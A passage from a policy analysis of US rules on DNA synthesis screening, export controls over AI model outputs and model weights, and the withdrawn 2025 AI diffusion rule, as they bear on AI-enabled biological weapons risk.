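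OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which carried out that part of the order, presented screening as a way to manage the risks of AI while keeping its benefits for biology. It required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers attested to their own compliance. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* said scientists should expect the requirement from 26 April 2025.

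Nine days after that date, Executive Order 14292 directed agencies to revise or replace the framework. A notice on ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* said an update would follow once a new version was available, which left it unclear whether the funding requirement still applied. The new version did not come out until 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline for a new screening policy.

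### The national screening policy of November 2026

The new policy makes suppliers prove that they screen. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers", according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

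To qualify, a supplier must run orders above a minimum length through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, has verified. It must also check who its customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST writes the standards and maintains both the list of worrying sequences and the algorithm that determines what belongs on it. Its staff will also test suppliers and screening software by trying to get past their defences.

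Benchtop machines are a harder problem because a laboratory that owns one no longer has to place an order. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines. The 2026 policy also requires each new machine to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. It allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

The penalties resemble those in the July policy. A violation can lead to immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility, and compliance again counts as material under the False Claims Act. The government is phasing the policy in over 340 days, so it will not take full effect until October 2027.

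AI-designed sequences have already tested the limits of screening software. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that screening companies responded with fixes.

Biosecurity specialists have broadly welcomed the policy while doubting parts of it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news article that retells a report by the journal *Science*, gives the views of three of them. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but worried that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time without assured funding. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected the policy to make misuse of DNA harder, but found some of its key terms vague and predicted a heavy workload for institutions' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules for benchtop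 synthesisers apply only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace older ones but does not require them to.

How much of this works may depend on NIST's funding. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available money, and the entire certification system relies on NIST's standards and tests. If Congress does not fund them, recipients could be required to buy from certified suppliers before many suppliers have had the chance to qualify.

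### Whom funding conditions miss

Both policies are conditions of federal funding, so an individual using personal savings or a biotechnology start-up relying on venture capital may still buy DNA from a supplier that does not screen.

The July policy extends a little beyond federally funded projects. An institution that receives any federal life sciences money must look for dangerous and potentially dangerous work in all its research, including projects paid for by a foundation or company, and report it to its main federal funder every year. The funder will then know about the privately funded work, though it cannot cut off the private money. For institutions with no federal funding, the policy "strongly encourages" equivalent oversight and warns that failing to provide it may affect their chances of getting federal money later, which gives a company that never expects to apply little reason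 to comply.

The first footnote of the U.S. Government policy states that "additional statutory action is required" to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research by American organisations. Under the policy, an interagency working group is to explore what to do about private funding.

Screening may spread beyond the orders the policy covers, because a supplier with both federal and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone. Esvelt hopes this will happen, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative observes that nothing requires it and that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. The policy calls for implementation that encourages screening of all orders, but it includes no means of enforcing this. A malicious buyer would therefore prefer the suppliers that are most likely not to screen.

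The rules reach AI companies even less. The July policy counts any company that conducts life sciences research as a research institution, so an AI company that took a federal grant for laboratory work would have to follow the same rules as a university. That is no longer far-fetched, because in 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein. If federal money funded a project like that, the partners would have to follow rules about the experiments and, from 2027, about where they bought their DNA, but they would not have to test what the model could tell its other users.

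### The campaign for mandatory screening

Many of the people who would have to follow a universal rule want one. An open letter, dated to 3 June by GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), asked Congress to require screening and record-keeping for synthetic DNA and the equipment that makes it. According to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, one of the letter's organisers, the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, former national security officials and leaders of American DNA suppliers.

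The letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* warns of a real possibility that, as AI models improve, lack of knowledge will do less to keep biological weapons out of malicious hands. It argues that keeping records would itself deter misuse, because buyers would know that investigators could trace their orders. The letter urges Congress to act during the current session and to set one national standard.

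The screening duty that the AI executives requested would fall on DNA suppliers. It may be sound policy, but it would cost the AI companies nothing. Anthropic proposed duties for developers in the same month, so at least one of the companies involved did not treat screening as a substitute for rules on models.

The main Senate bill is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced on 29 January 2026 with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, it would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers. It would also create a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, and order a review of federal biosecurity powers followed by a plan to fill the gaps. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis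 screening protects American biotech* adds that the mandate would cover every supplier selling to customers in the United States and that the bill provides for audits and adversarial tests.

The House also has a bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative urged their sponsors to combine them and aim for enactment early in the next Congress. Bills that do not pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them. California's legislature has considered its own screening bill, Assembly Bill 1864. Gammack gives it credit but fears that differing state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

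### Objections on cost and scope

Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally forces a supplier to turn a customer away. Gammack acknowledges these drawbacks and sees them as the reason for a mandate, because under a voluntary system a company that skips screening may win the sale. A universal rule would remove that advantage, but suppliers would still have to pay for screening and would presumably pass some of the cost on to laboratories.

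*Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) argues that the cost is modest. It cites a United Kingdom analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening, and expects a broadly similar result in the United States. Any such figure depends on how likely an attack is and how many attacks screening would prevent. Because there is very little evidence on either, the analysis is a weak basis for a precise ratio, though it is reasonable to argue that screening could pay for itself.

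A related worry is regulatory capture, in which established companies shape a rule to suit themselves and burden smaller rivals. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists it among the main challenges for screening policy, along with the limits of American jurisdiction and gridlock in Congress. Hovde and colleagues reply that uniform standards would prevent capture. The outcome would depend largely on details such as whether a small supplier could get approved screening software cheaply. Large suppliers support a mandate and know the burden first-hand, but they would also gain if cheaper competitors had to bear it, so their support does not settle the question.

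Others object that screening covers too little. Gronvall points out that the November policy applies only within the United States and that synthetic DNA is not the only route to a dangerous pathogen. She considers screening necessary, but wants more money for vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences that would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. Hopkins is more hopeful about the policy's reach abroad, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt American standards without a treaty.

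These objections concern how much a screening law would achieve and what else the country needs, but they are not a strong case for exempting private buyers. A dangerous order carries the same risk whoever pays for it. The current rules cover only federally funded buyers because the president can attach conditions to grants without new legislation.

### The funding rules and the five tests

The table compares the two funding policies with S. 3741, the Senate screening bill, as it would operate if Congress passed it.

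| Test for a mandate | July 2026 research policy | November 2026 screening policy | S. 3741, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the AI model itself | No: it does not prohibit purely computational work, except where an entity of concern is involved | No: it covers DNA, RNA and the machines that make them | No: it would cover DNA suppliers |
| Binds private developers without federal money or exports | No | No | No: it would bind private DNA suppliers, but not AI developers |
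| Takes effect because of a model's biological capability | No: it depends on the likely result of an experiment | No: it depends on the buyer's funding | No: it would depend on the sale of synthetic DNA |
| Requires testing or safeguards before a model's release | No | No | No |
| Gives a named agency enforcement powers with penalties | Yes, against recipients: funding agencies can withdraw money and bar them from more | Yes, against recipients, in the same way | Partly: Commerce would require screening, with audits, but of suppliers only |

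A funding condition could come much closer to a mandate than these. An agency could require academic groups that build biological design tools with federal grants to test each tool for dangerous capabilities before publishing its weights. That rule would cover the model itself before release, and groups that broke it would lose funding. It would still not apply to the companies behind the leading chatbots unless they took federal research money, and grant recipients could object that developers elsewhere remained free to publish similar tools. The July policy provides for monitoring the field instead.

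## Can export controls reach biological knowledge produced by an AI model?

Export controls can probably reach some of the answers about making dangerous pathogens that an AI model gives to people abroad and to foreign nationals in the United States. They do not normally reach the same answers given to an American in the United States. Unlike the select agent rules, export controls cover information as well as physical material, and unlike funding conditions, they bind companies that take no federal money.

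### When an export needs a licence

The modern system rests on the Export Control Reform Act, which became law on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security carries out the Act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The bureau's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) explains that the Act directs the president to control exports, and also what Americans do in connection with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Cremean (2026), in *AI Export Controls*, reads the Act as authorising controls on commercial AI because the Act covers technologies with both civilian and military uses.

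Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the EAR cover nearly everything in the United States, as well as American-origin goods, software and technology anywhere in the world. Not all of these items need a licence. To find out whether one does, an exporter checks whether it appears on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and then considers the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Unlisted items usually need no licence unless the recipient or the use is a problem.

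An export does not have to cross a border. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the same building, the EAR treat the release as a deemed export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. American citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the former official Chris McGuire recalled that the Biden administration exempted most of its emerging-technology controls from this rule out of concern for American businesses.

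Commerce can also impose a licence requirement on one company through an "is informed" letter. It may give the notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. The Georgetown research centre CSET gives the example of a firm about to send an otherwise uncontrolled AI model to a foreign buyer. If Commerce saw a risk that the model would help develop a missile, it could tell the firm that it needed a licence, and would probably refuse one. In June 2026 Commerce used such a letter to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models.

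Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes that civil liability for exporting without a required licence is strict, so the government can penalise even an honest mistake without proving intent. Wilful violations are crimes, punishable under the Act by up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

### The controls closest to biological weapons

The Commerce Control List covers dangerous pathogens and toxins, some equipment that could help produce them, and related technology. These entries follow the lists of the Australia Group, whose 43 members coordinate their controls to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons. *Export administration regulations*, a Bureau of Industry and Security rule amending the EAR, extended the licence requirements for this equipment and technology to every destination outside the group.

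*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives examples of controlled technology: a company's proprietary information on producing Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain or the toxin ricin. A company can send some biological technology to Australia Group countries without a licence. Agents designed or modified for military purposes come under a separate State Department regime, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which requires permission for almost any release of controlled technical data to a foreign person.

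An item on no control list may still need a licence because of how the recipient plans to use it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows that it will be used to design, develop, produce or stockpile a biological weapon. No licence exceptions apply, and Commerce must refuse an export that would materially contribute to the weapon. The bureau's *Amendments Affecting the Country Scope of the Chemical/Biological End-User/End-Use Controls* (2005) extended this rule worldwide.

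A companion rule restricts people, whether or not they export anything. The eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* prohibits Americans and American companies from supporting biological weapons work anywhere without a licence. Support includes any service that the person knows "may assist or benefit" that work. Until 2021, the rule applied only if the person knew that the activity would "directly assist" a weapon, which was harder to show. Bloomfield and colleagues read the rule as covering weapons work inside the United States too. On that reading, it would be the export provision best suited to domestic misuse of a chatbot.

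Both rules depend heavily on what the company knew. The EAR define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so a company cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. But, as with the criminal ban, a general awareness that some customer might misuse a chatbot is probably not enough. Commerce can send the company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a specific activity, whatever the company knew before, but Commerce must first identify the risk itself.

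### When information escapes control

The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. General biology does not meet this definition, and information that does can still be exempt from control if it is public or about to be made public.

Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, technology and software fall outside the EAR once someone has made them available to the public without restricting further distribution. It is enough to post them on an open website, place them in a public library, or submit a paper to a journal with the intention of publishing it.

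A separate exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. The researchers must intend to publish and must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The exclusion would therefore usually cover a university group's draft paper on a listed virus, but not a company's confidential results. If a company planned to publish findings but then decides to keep them secret, they become subject to the EAR.

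Commerce has narrowed the exclusion for published material before. A file ready to load into a machine to make a gun frame stays subject to the EAR even after someone posts it online. Commerce could follow this precedent and write a similar exception for some kinds of biological instructions. But a rule against sharing published science would face a much more serious First Amendment challenge and could hinder vaccine researchers.

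### Can a model's answer be an export?

Just Security's article argues that export controls can reach biological knowledge produced by an AI model, because the legal definitions depend on what the information contains and not on who or what produced it. If an engineer would need a licence to email a set of instructions to a foreign customer, a company should need one when its model writes the same instructions for that customer.

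The article supports this with tests by the Law Reform Institute, a legal research organisation. Working with an ITAR specialist, the testers asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of military technology. The testers did not try to defeat the models' safeguards, so a determined user might have obtained more.

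That is reasonable evidence that models can produce some kind of controlled information, but weaker evidence about biology. The institute has not disclosed which categories it tested, and nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right. It is also unclear whether incorrect instructions would count as information necessary to make anything.

This argument covers only answers that contain controlled technology, not all access to a powerful model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that all such access is an export, since a chatbot user never sees the model's weights or source code, and Commerce has said that merely potential access to technology does not release it. That objection does not apply when an answer contains controlled technology, because the user receives it. But the government would then have to identify particular information and the controlled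 item it relates to, and could not rely on a general fear about the model's future answers.

**Who is the exporter?** The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to determine and control the sending of the item. According to Just Security's article, the exporter for a closed model is most defensibly the company that built it and gave the user access. The company decides what safeguards to use and who gets access, and the foreign user is the recipient. This reading is sensible, but the definition is written for someone who decides to send a known item, and an AI company usually does not know what its model will write.

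Under strict civil liability, the developer could be responsible for listed technology in an answer that no employee saw. On the article's interpretation, the developer would not automatically be excused because a user tricked the model into answering. The weapons end-use rules, by contrast, require knowledge. The developer could gain that knowledge through its own monitoring, for example if staff reviewed a flagged conversation in which a user described plans for an attack and then let the user continue.

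The most damaging objection for biology is that the model's answer may already be public. Models learn largely from public sources, and an answer that merely repeats a published protocol is excluded from the EAR. Just Security's article replies that a model can combine scattered facts into something unpublished, and that a private answer to one user is not a publication. This reply is strongest when an expert asks for a new way to alter a virus. A novice may get a great deal of help from a clear explanation of published papers, but the exclusion protects that kind of help. Export controls are therefore likely to cover more of the danger from skilled users than from novices, who are the usual worry about chatbots.

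Commerce and the State Department could settle some of this by issuing guidance. Bloomfield and colleagues were still asking both agencies for it in December 2025.

### One answer, three users

Suppose an American company runs a closed model on servers in the United States. Three people receive the same answer from it, which contains unpublished technology for producing a listed pathogen. The company has no reason to suspect any of them. If a model's answer can be an export, the EAR treat the three as follows.

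| User | Is the answer an export? | Does the company need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| A person abroad | Yes, because the information leaves the United States | Generally yes outside the Australia Group; often no inside it |
| A foreign national in the United States on a temporary visa | Yes, a deemed export to the user's home country | The same as for a person in that country |
| An American citizen or permanent resident in the United States | No | No |

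The American may be just as dangerous as the other two, but the EAR expressly exclude transfers of technology or software between people in the United States who are not foreign persons. If the American forwarded the answer abroad, that would be a new export, and the American would be responsible for it. The company's position would change only if it learned that the user was working on a weapon. If it then continued to help, it could be breaking the rule on support by U.S. persons and might face prosecution under the criminal ban on biological weapons.

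In practice, a company would struggle to tell the three users apart. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that AI services do not ask for nationality at registration and that users can easily disguise their location. Even if the company knew who each user was, it would still have to decide whether an answer is controlled, which can take an expert hours, while a chatbot responds in seconds.

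The simplest solution is to block the dangerous answer for everyone, which would also stop the American user. Just Security's article warns that doing this across all controlled technology, from aircraft to computer chips, would cripple the models for ordinary work. The problem is smaller for biology alone, and Anthropic already uses classifiers that detect risky requests. The threat of export penalties could encourage other companies to do the same, but it would not set a standard for how good their filters must be.

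### The effect on safety testing

The same rules can make it harder to test whether a model is dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how companies and outside specialists write difficult biological questions, try to defeat the model's safeguards and record what the model produces. Many of the best specialists are foreign nationals. If the questions or results contain controlled information, sharing them with those specialists inside the United States may be a deemed export.

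The EAR's licence-free treatment of Australia Group countries helps with many of these specialists, and Commerce can approve repeated transfers to named people for several years. The ITAR are stricter, and their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude controlled information about biological agents. A first licence under either regime can take a month or more, while AI companies often want to finish testing in weeks. A company could then delay its release, or exclude foreign experts and accept a poorer test.

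American testers also worry that their work could breach the ban on supporting weapons work, which covers services that may assist in designing a weapon. Bloomfield and colleagues think that testing a model in good faith should not count as support, which is surely the better reading, but they want the Commerce Department to confirm it. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation to test models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without individual licences.

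It is hard to tell how much testing these rules have prevented. Bloomfield and colleagues identify a legal obstacle, and OpenAI's request suggests that it matters in practice, but neither shows how many tests companies have cancelled or weakened. The rules may also prompt some testing, since a company that fears liability for its model's answers has a reason to check them first. An exemption for genuine safety tests would remove most of the obstacle without weakening that incentive.

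### Why published weights are largely out of reach

Developers of open-weight models can avoid most of these controls by publishing the weights. Weights that a company keeps private are subject to the EAR. Once the company posts them for anyone to download and share, the exclusion for published software and technology generally applies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that even ECCN 4E091, the 2025 control on AI model weights, did not cover published weights. A developer that limits who may download a model, or forbids users to share it, may not qualify for the exclusion.

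Publishing a model's weights also removes the exporter that the argument about answers depends on. Someone who downloads the model can run it privately, so the developer neither sends the answer nor knows that anyone asked the question. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints".

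Export controls could target the computing power needed to run large models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports that members of Congress are increasingly interested in restricting foreign customers' remote access to advanced chips through cloud services. Such a restriction could make the largest models harder to use abroad, but it would do little about biological design tools that run on ordinary hardware, or about users in the United States.

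The other obvious time to apply controls is before publication, while the developer still has the only copies. Commerce might send an "is informed" letter then, but whether it could use one to stop publication is untested. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

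A separate article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check their customers, which would destroy the openness that makes these models useful, and would do little about misuse at home. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also opposes a ban, but would require developers to reduce the risks to acceptable levels. This is the more promising approach for biology, because a duty to make the model safer before release would help wherever the user lived. Such a duty would be a domestic safety law, which export control agencies do not currently have.

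Foreign open-weight models weaken export controls, just as they would weaken a domestic mandate. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that government evaluators judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. That comparison did not measure biological ability.

### Export controls and the five tests

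| Test for a mandate | Control list and deemed exports | Weapons end-use and U.S.-person rules |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the AI model itself | Partly: some answers may count as technology, but the biological entries cover pathogens, equipment and related technology | Partly: they can cover a private model or a service that uses it |
| Binds private developers without federal money or exports | No: federal money is irrelevant, but there must be an export | Partly: the U.S.-person rule needs no export, but the developer must know of the weapons work or receive a notice |
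| Takes effect because of a model's biological capability | No: it depends on the information, its destination and the recipient's nationality | No: they depend on the intended use and what the developer knows |
| Requires testing or safeguards before a model's release | No | No |
| Gives a named agency enforcement powers with penalties | Yes: Commerce | Yes: Commerce |

Commerce could come closer to meeting the first test by putting AI models themselves on the control list, as it did with ECCN 4E091 in January 2025. But even an entry based on biological capability would leave a developer free to give an untested model to any American.

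## What did the 2025 AI diffusion rule do about model weights, and why was it withdrawn?

The AI diffusion rule required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed AI models abroad. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and put those weights on the Commerce Control List as ECCN 4E091. Commerce never enforced the entry and deleted it in November 2026. The department cited biological weapons as one reason for the rule, but a model's ability in biology did not affect whether its developer needed a licence.

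### Which models ECCN 4E091 covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) controlled a model's parameters, the values it learns in training, if training had used at least 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computational operations. That total included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not data collection and preparation.

The bureau used training computation as a stand-in for performance, because models trained with more computation generally perform better, and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because companies already stored the weights of smaller models around the world, and foreign developers offered similar ones. Government experts expected the next generation of models, trained at about that scale, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

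Entry 4E091 did not apply to published model weights, however much computation had gone into training them. The bureau judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks "for now", because they let small companies build products and independent researchers study safety. It also judged that the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones.

Published models could also raise the threshold for closed ones. The rule did not control a closed model if its developer had used less computation than it would take to match the most capable published model on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. For example, if matching the best published model came to require 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer be controlled, on the theory that nobody would steal it when they could download a better one. The government's AI Safety Institute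 and the Department of Energy were to judge which published model was most capable. A developer could classify its own model or ask Commerce to do so.

The theory is sound for general ability but weaker for biology, because the benchmarks were general. A closed model built for virology could have left the list when somebody published a better general chatbot, even if the chatbot was much worse at virology. A Chinese company's release could also have loosened the American control, because it didn't matter who published the stronger model.

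A company could also train a published model further in private, and the result would stay outside 4E091 if the extra training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the computation needed to match the strongest published model, whichever was higher. That limit was generous for adding specialised biological knowledge to an existing model.

### Who could receive the weights

Covered weights needed a licence for every foreign destination, but the prospects of getting one depended on where the recipient had its headquarters. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulatory text, lists 18 favoured partners, among them Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Commerce would presume denial for recipients headquartered anywhere else abroad, which put Poland and Portugal in the same position as China. (The bureau's explanatory notes say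 at one point that this presumption would apply to every application, but the binding text is narrower.)

Many transfers to the favoured partners needed no application. A licence exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country, and let them keep the weights anywhere except Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes, which include China. In return, from 15 January 2026, they had to store the weights under strict security conditions:

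- The data centre had to meet demanding federal cybersecurity standards, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year.
- The rooms holding the servers could have no windows, and the site needed either a constant guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
- The weights had to sit on devices that no other organisation used.
- The operator had to monitor and limit how fast information could leave through any connection to the weights. If someone could extract them within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, reviewed interface.
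- Staff with unescorted access needed vetting, and the operator had to run a programme against insider threats.

These conditions would have made theft harder. They are similar in spirit to the select agent rules for Tier 1 laboratories, which also use a 15-minute response time. But they only governed how the weights were guarded, so a company could satisfy all of them without running any biological tests on the model.

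The rule also covered some weights trained outside the United States, through a foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to certain foreign-made items produced with American technology. Weights that met the 4E091 definition became subject to the EAR if the developer trained them abroad on advanced chips subject to American export controls. A French company with such a model would have needed a licence to send it to a Brazilian company, and Commerce would have started from a presumption of denial. The bureau believed that nobody could train at this scale without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers relied on chips made with American technology.

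The rule also included a warning for cloud companies that rented computing power to customers headquartered outside the partner countries to train covered models. The companies were to ask whether the customer planned to export the model, and to make sure that someone applied for a licence.

Most of the rule dealt with advanced chips. It required a licence to send them to any country but largely exempted the 18 partners. It kept the existing restrictions on China and set quotas for most other countries. The quotas used total processing performance, Commerce's measure of a chip's computing power.

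The rule placed no new restriction on using a model through an app or a programming interface, so a Brazilian customer who could not receive the weights could still use the model. It also let permanent employees of companies based in the United States or a partner country work with the weights without a licence, whatever their nationality.

### Biological weapons among the reasons

The bureau discussed weapons of mass destruction at some length, citing an intelligence assessment that AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop them and a similar finding by the Department of Homeland Security. Its main example was a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could give people without expertise protocols and troubleshooting advice. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet on the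 rule, also listed weapons of mass destruction among the dangers, along with cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

The weights mattered to this argument because anyone who has them can more easily remove the developer's safeguards. The bureau warned that a terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights might gain permanent access to all its capabilities.

The argument is a good reason to prevent theft, but the bureau's example does not fit the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations. The example combines a design tool's training data with the kind of help a chatbot gives, and a design tool was much less likely than a leading chatbot to reach that threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order had set a separate, lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but the diffusion rule used one threshold for every kind of model. The rule's formal ground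 for controlling the weights was "regional stability", plus an anti-terrorism control for a few countries such as Iran and North Korea.

### The threshold applied to four models

The figures below are invented to show how the test worked. In this example, no published model has yet raised the threshold above 10^26, and the foreign recipient is a company headquartered in Brazil, which was not on the list of partners.

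| Model | Training operations | Sending the weights to the Brazilian company | Releasing the model in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological design tool, private weights | 2 × 10^24 | No licence under 4E091 | No duty |
| Chatbot, private weights | 3 × 10^26 | Licence needed, with denial presumed | No duty |
| The same chatbot, weights published | 3 × 10^26 | No licence under 4E091 | No duty |
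| A design tool 150 times larger in training, private weights | 3 × 10^26 | Licence needed, with denial presumed | No duty |

The smaller design tool would have had to be trained with 50 times as much computation before 4E091 applied, even if it were the best tool in the world for redesigning a virus. The separate rules on weapons end uses would still have applied if the developer knew what the recipient planned. In January 2025 the bureau knew of no open-weight model of any kind trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the real design tools that researchers had published were also below the threshold. They were also exempt because they were public.

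The last column is the same in every row because 4E091 applied only to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. An American developer could have trained a model with a thousand times the threshold, skipped every biological test and sold access to it across the United States without any obligation to Commerce under this entry. It could also have lawfully published the weights for the whole world, although it would have faced a presumption of denial if it sent covered weights to a single Brazilian company. The rule's security guidelines ended with a statement that nothing in them should prevent intentional publication.

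### Eighteen months unenforced

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. The department promised to publish a formal rescission and, at a later date, a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

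According to the law firm Pillsbury, the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until then, so companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked in November 2025 whether the announcement was a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, answered the question on 12 May 2026 in its decision *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*.

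Commerce argued that it had only described how it would use its discretion at the start of a longer process. GAO disagreed, because Commerce had told its staff not to enforce the rule against anyone and could not identify any process in which that instruction was provisional. GAO considered the promise to rescind the rule only a plan, but found that the refusal to enforce it was a final policy that Congress could review. GAO also confirmed that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect. GAO's decision gave Congress a way to challenge the policy but did not require Commerce to start enforcing 4E091.

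By then Commerce had already tried once to clarify the matter. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. The government's regulatory agenda had described the final rule as rescinding parts of the diffusion rule and creating a more streamlined framework.

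The formal rescission took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule removed most of the diffusion rule, including 4E091. The new rule kept the worldwide product rule for chips and a licence exception for companies that manufacture them. The product rule for weights had applied only to items listed under 4E091, so it no longer covered anything once that entry was removed.

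### Objections and defence

The Trump administration's stated reasons for withdrawing the rule concerned industry and competition. GAO quotes Commerce calling the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The department said it wanted to protect companies from the rule's effects and maintain American dominance in AI. Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) received 67 public comments.

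The chip controls caused trouble because they set a default quota for most countries of 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027, and left several members of the European Union outside the favoured group. The objections are weaker against 4E091, the control on model weights. An American company could have sold access to its model over the internet nearly anywhere, and could have kept the weights in its own data centre in Brazil if it met the security conditions. Meeting those conditions would have cost money, and a developer that wanted to hand its weights to a customer outside the partner countries would probably have lost the sale. These burdens would have fallen on a small number of companies.

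A more serious problem with 4E091 was that it used computation as the test. The bureau noted that better algorithms had let closed developers get more ability from the same amount of computation. As methods improve, a model trained with well under 10^26 operations may be able to do what once required more, and a fixed threshold would not cover it. The adjustment for published models could not fix this because it could only raise the threshold.

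The Biden administration justified the rule by arguing first that weights are easy to copy and impossible to recall, so one theft could spread a model across the world. Because Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, requiring a licence only for exports to China would leave obvious ways around the rule. The bureau also argued that releasing advanced weights abroad in stages would give people time to understand each generation's risks and develop safeguards before the weights spread.

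This is partly persuasive on theft, but the security conditions applied only to weights that a company had exported. A developer that kept its weights in the United States had no duty under 4E091 to guard them, so a thief could have tried an American data centre instead. The argument about buying time is the most relevant to biology. The rule would have delayed the spread of a dangerous model abroad, but it did not require developers to use that time to test their models or improve their safeguards. It left that to the companies or to some later law.

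### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The rule that removed 4E091 was mainly about Chinese companies renting American computing power. Export controls had made it hard for them to import the best chips, but they could still use those chips over the internet in data centres outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies getting round the existing limits. It also says, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

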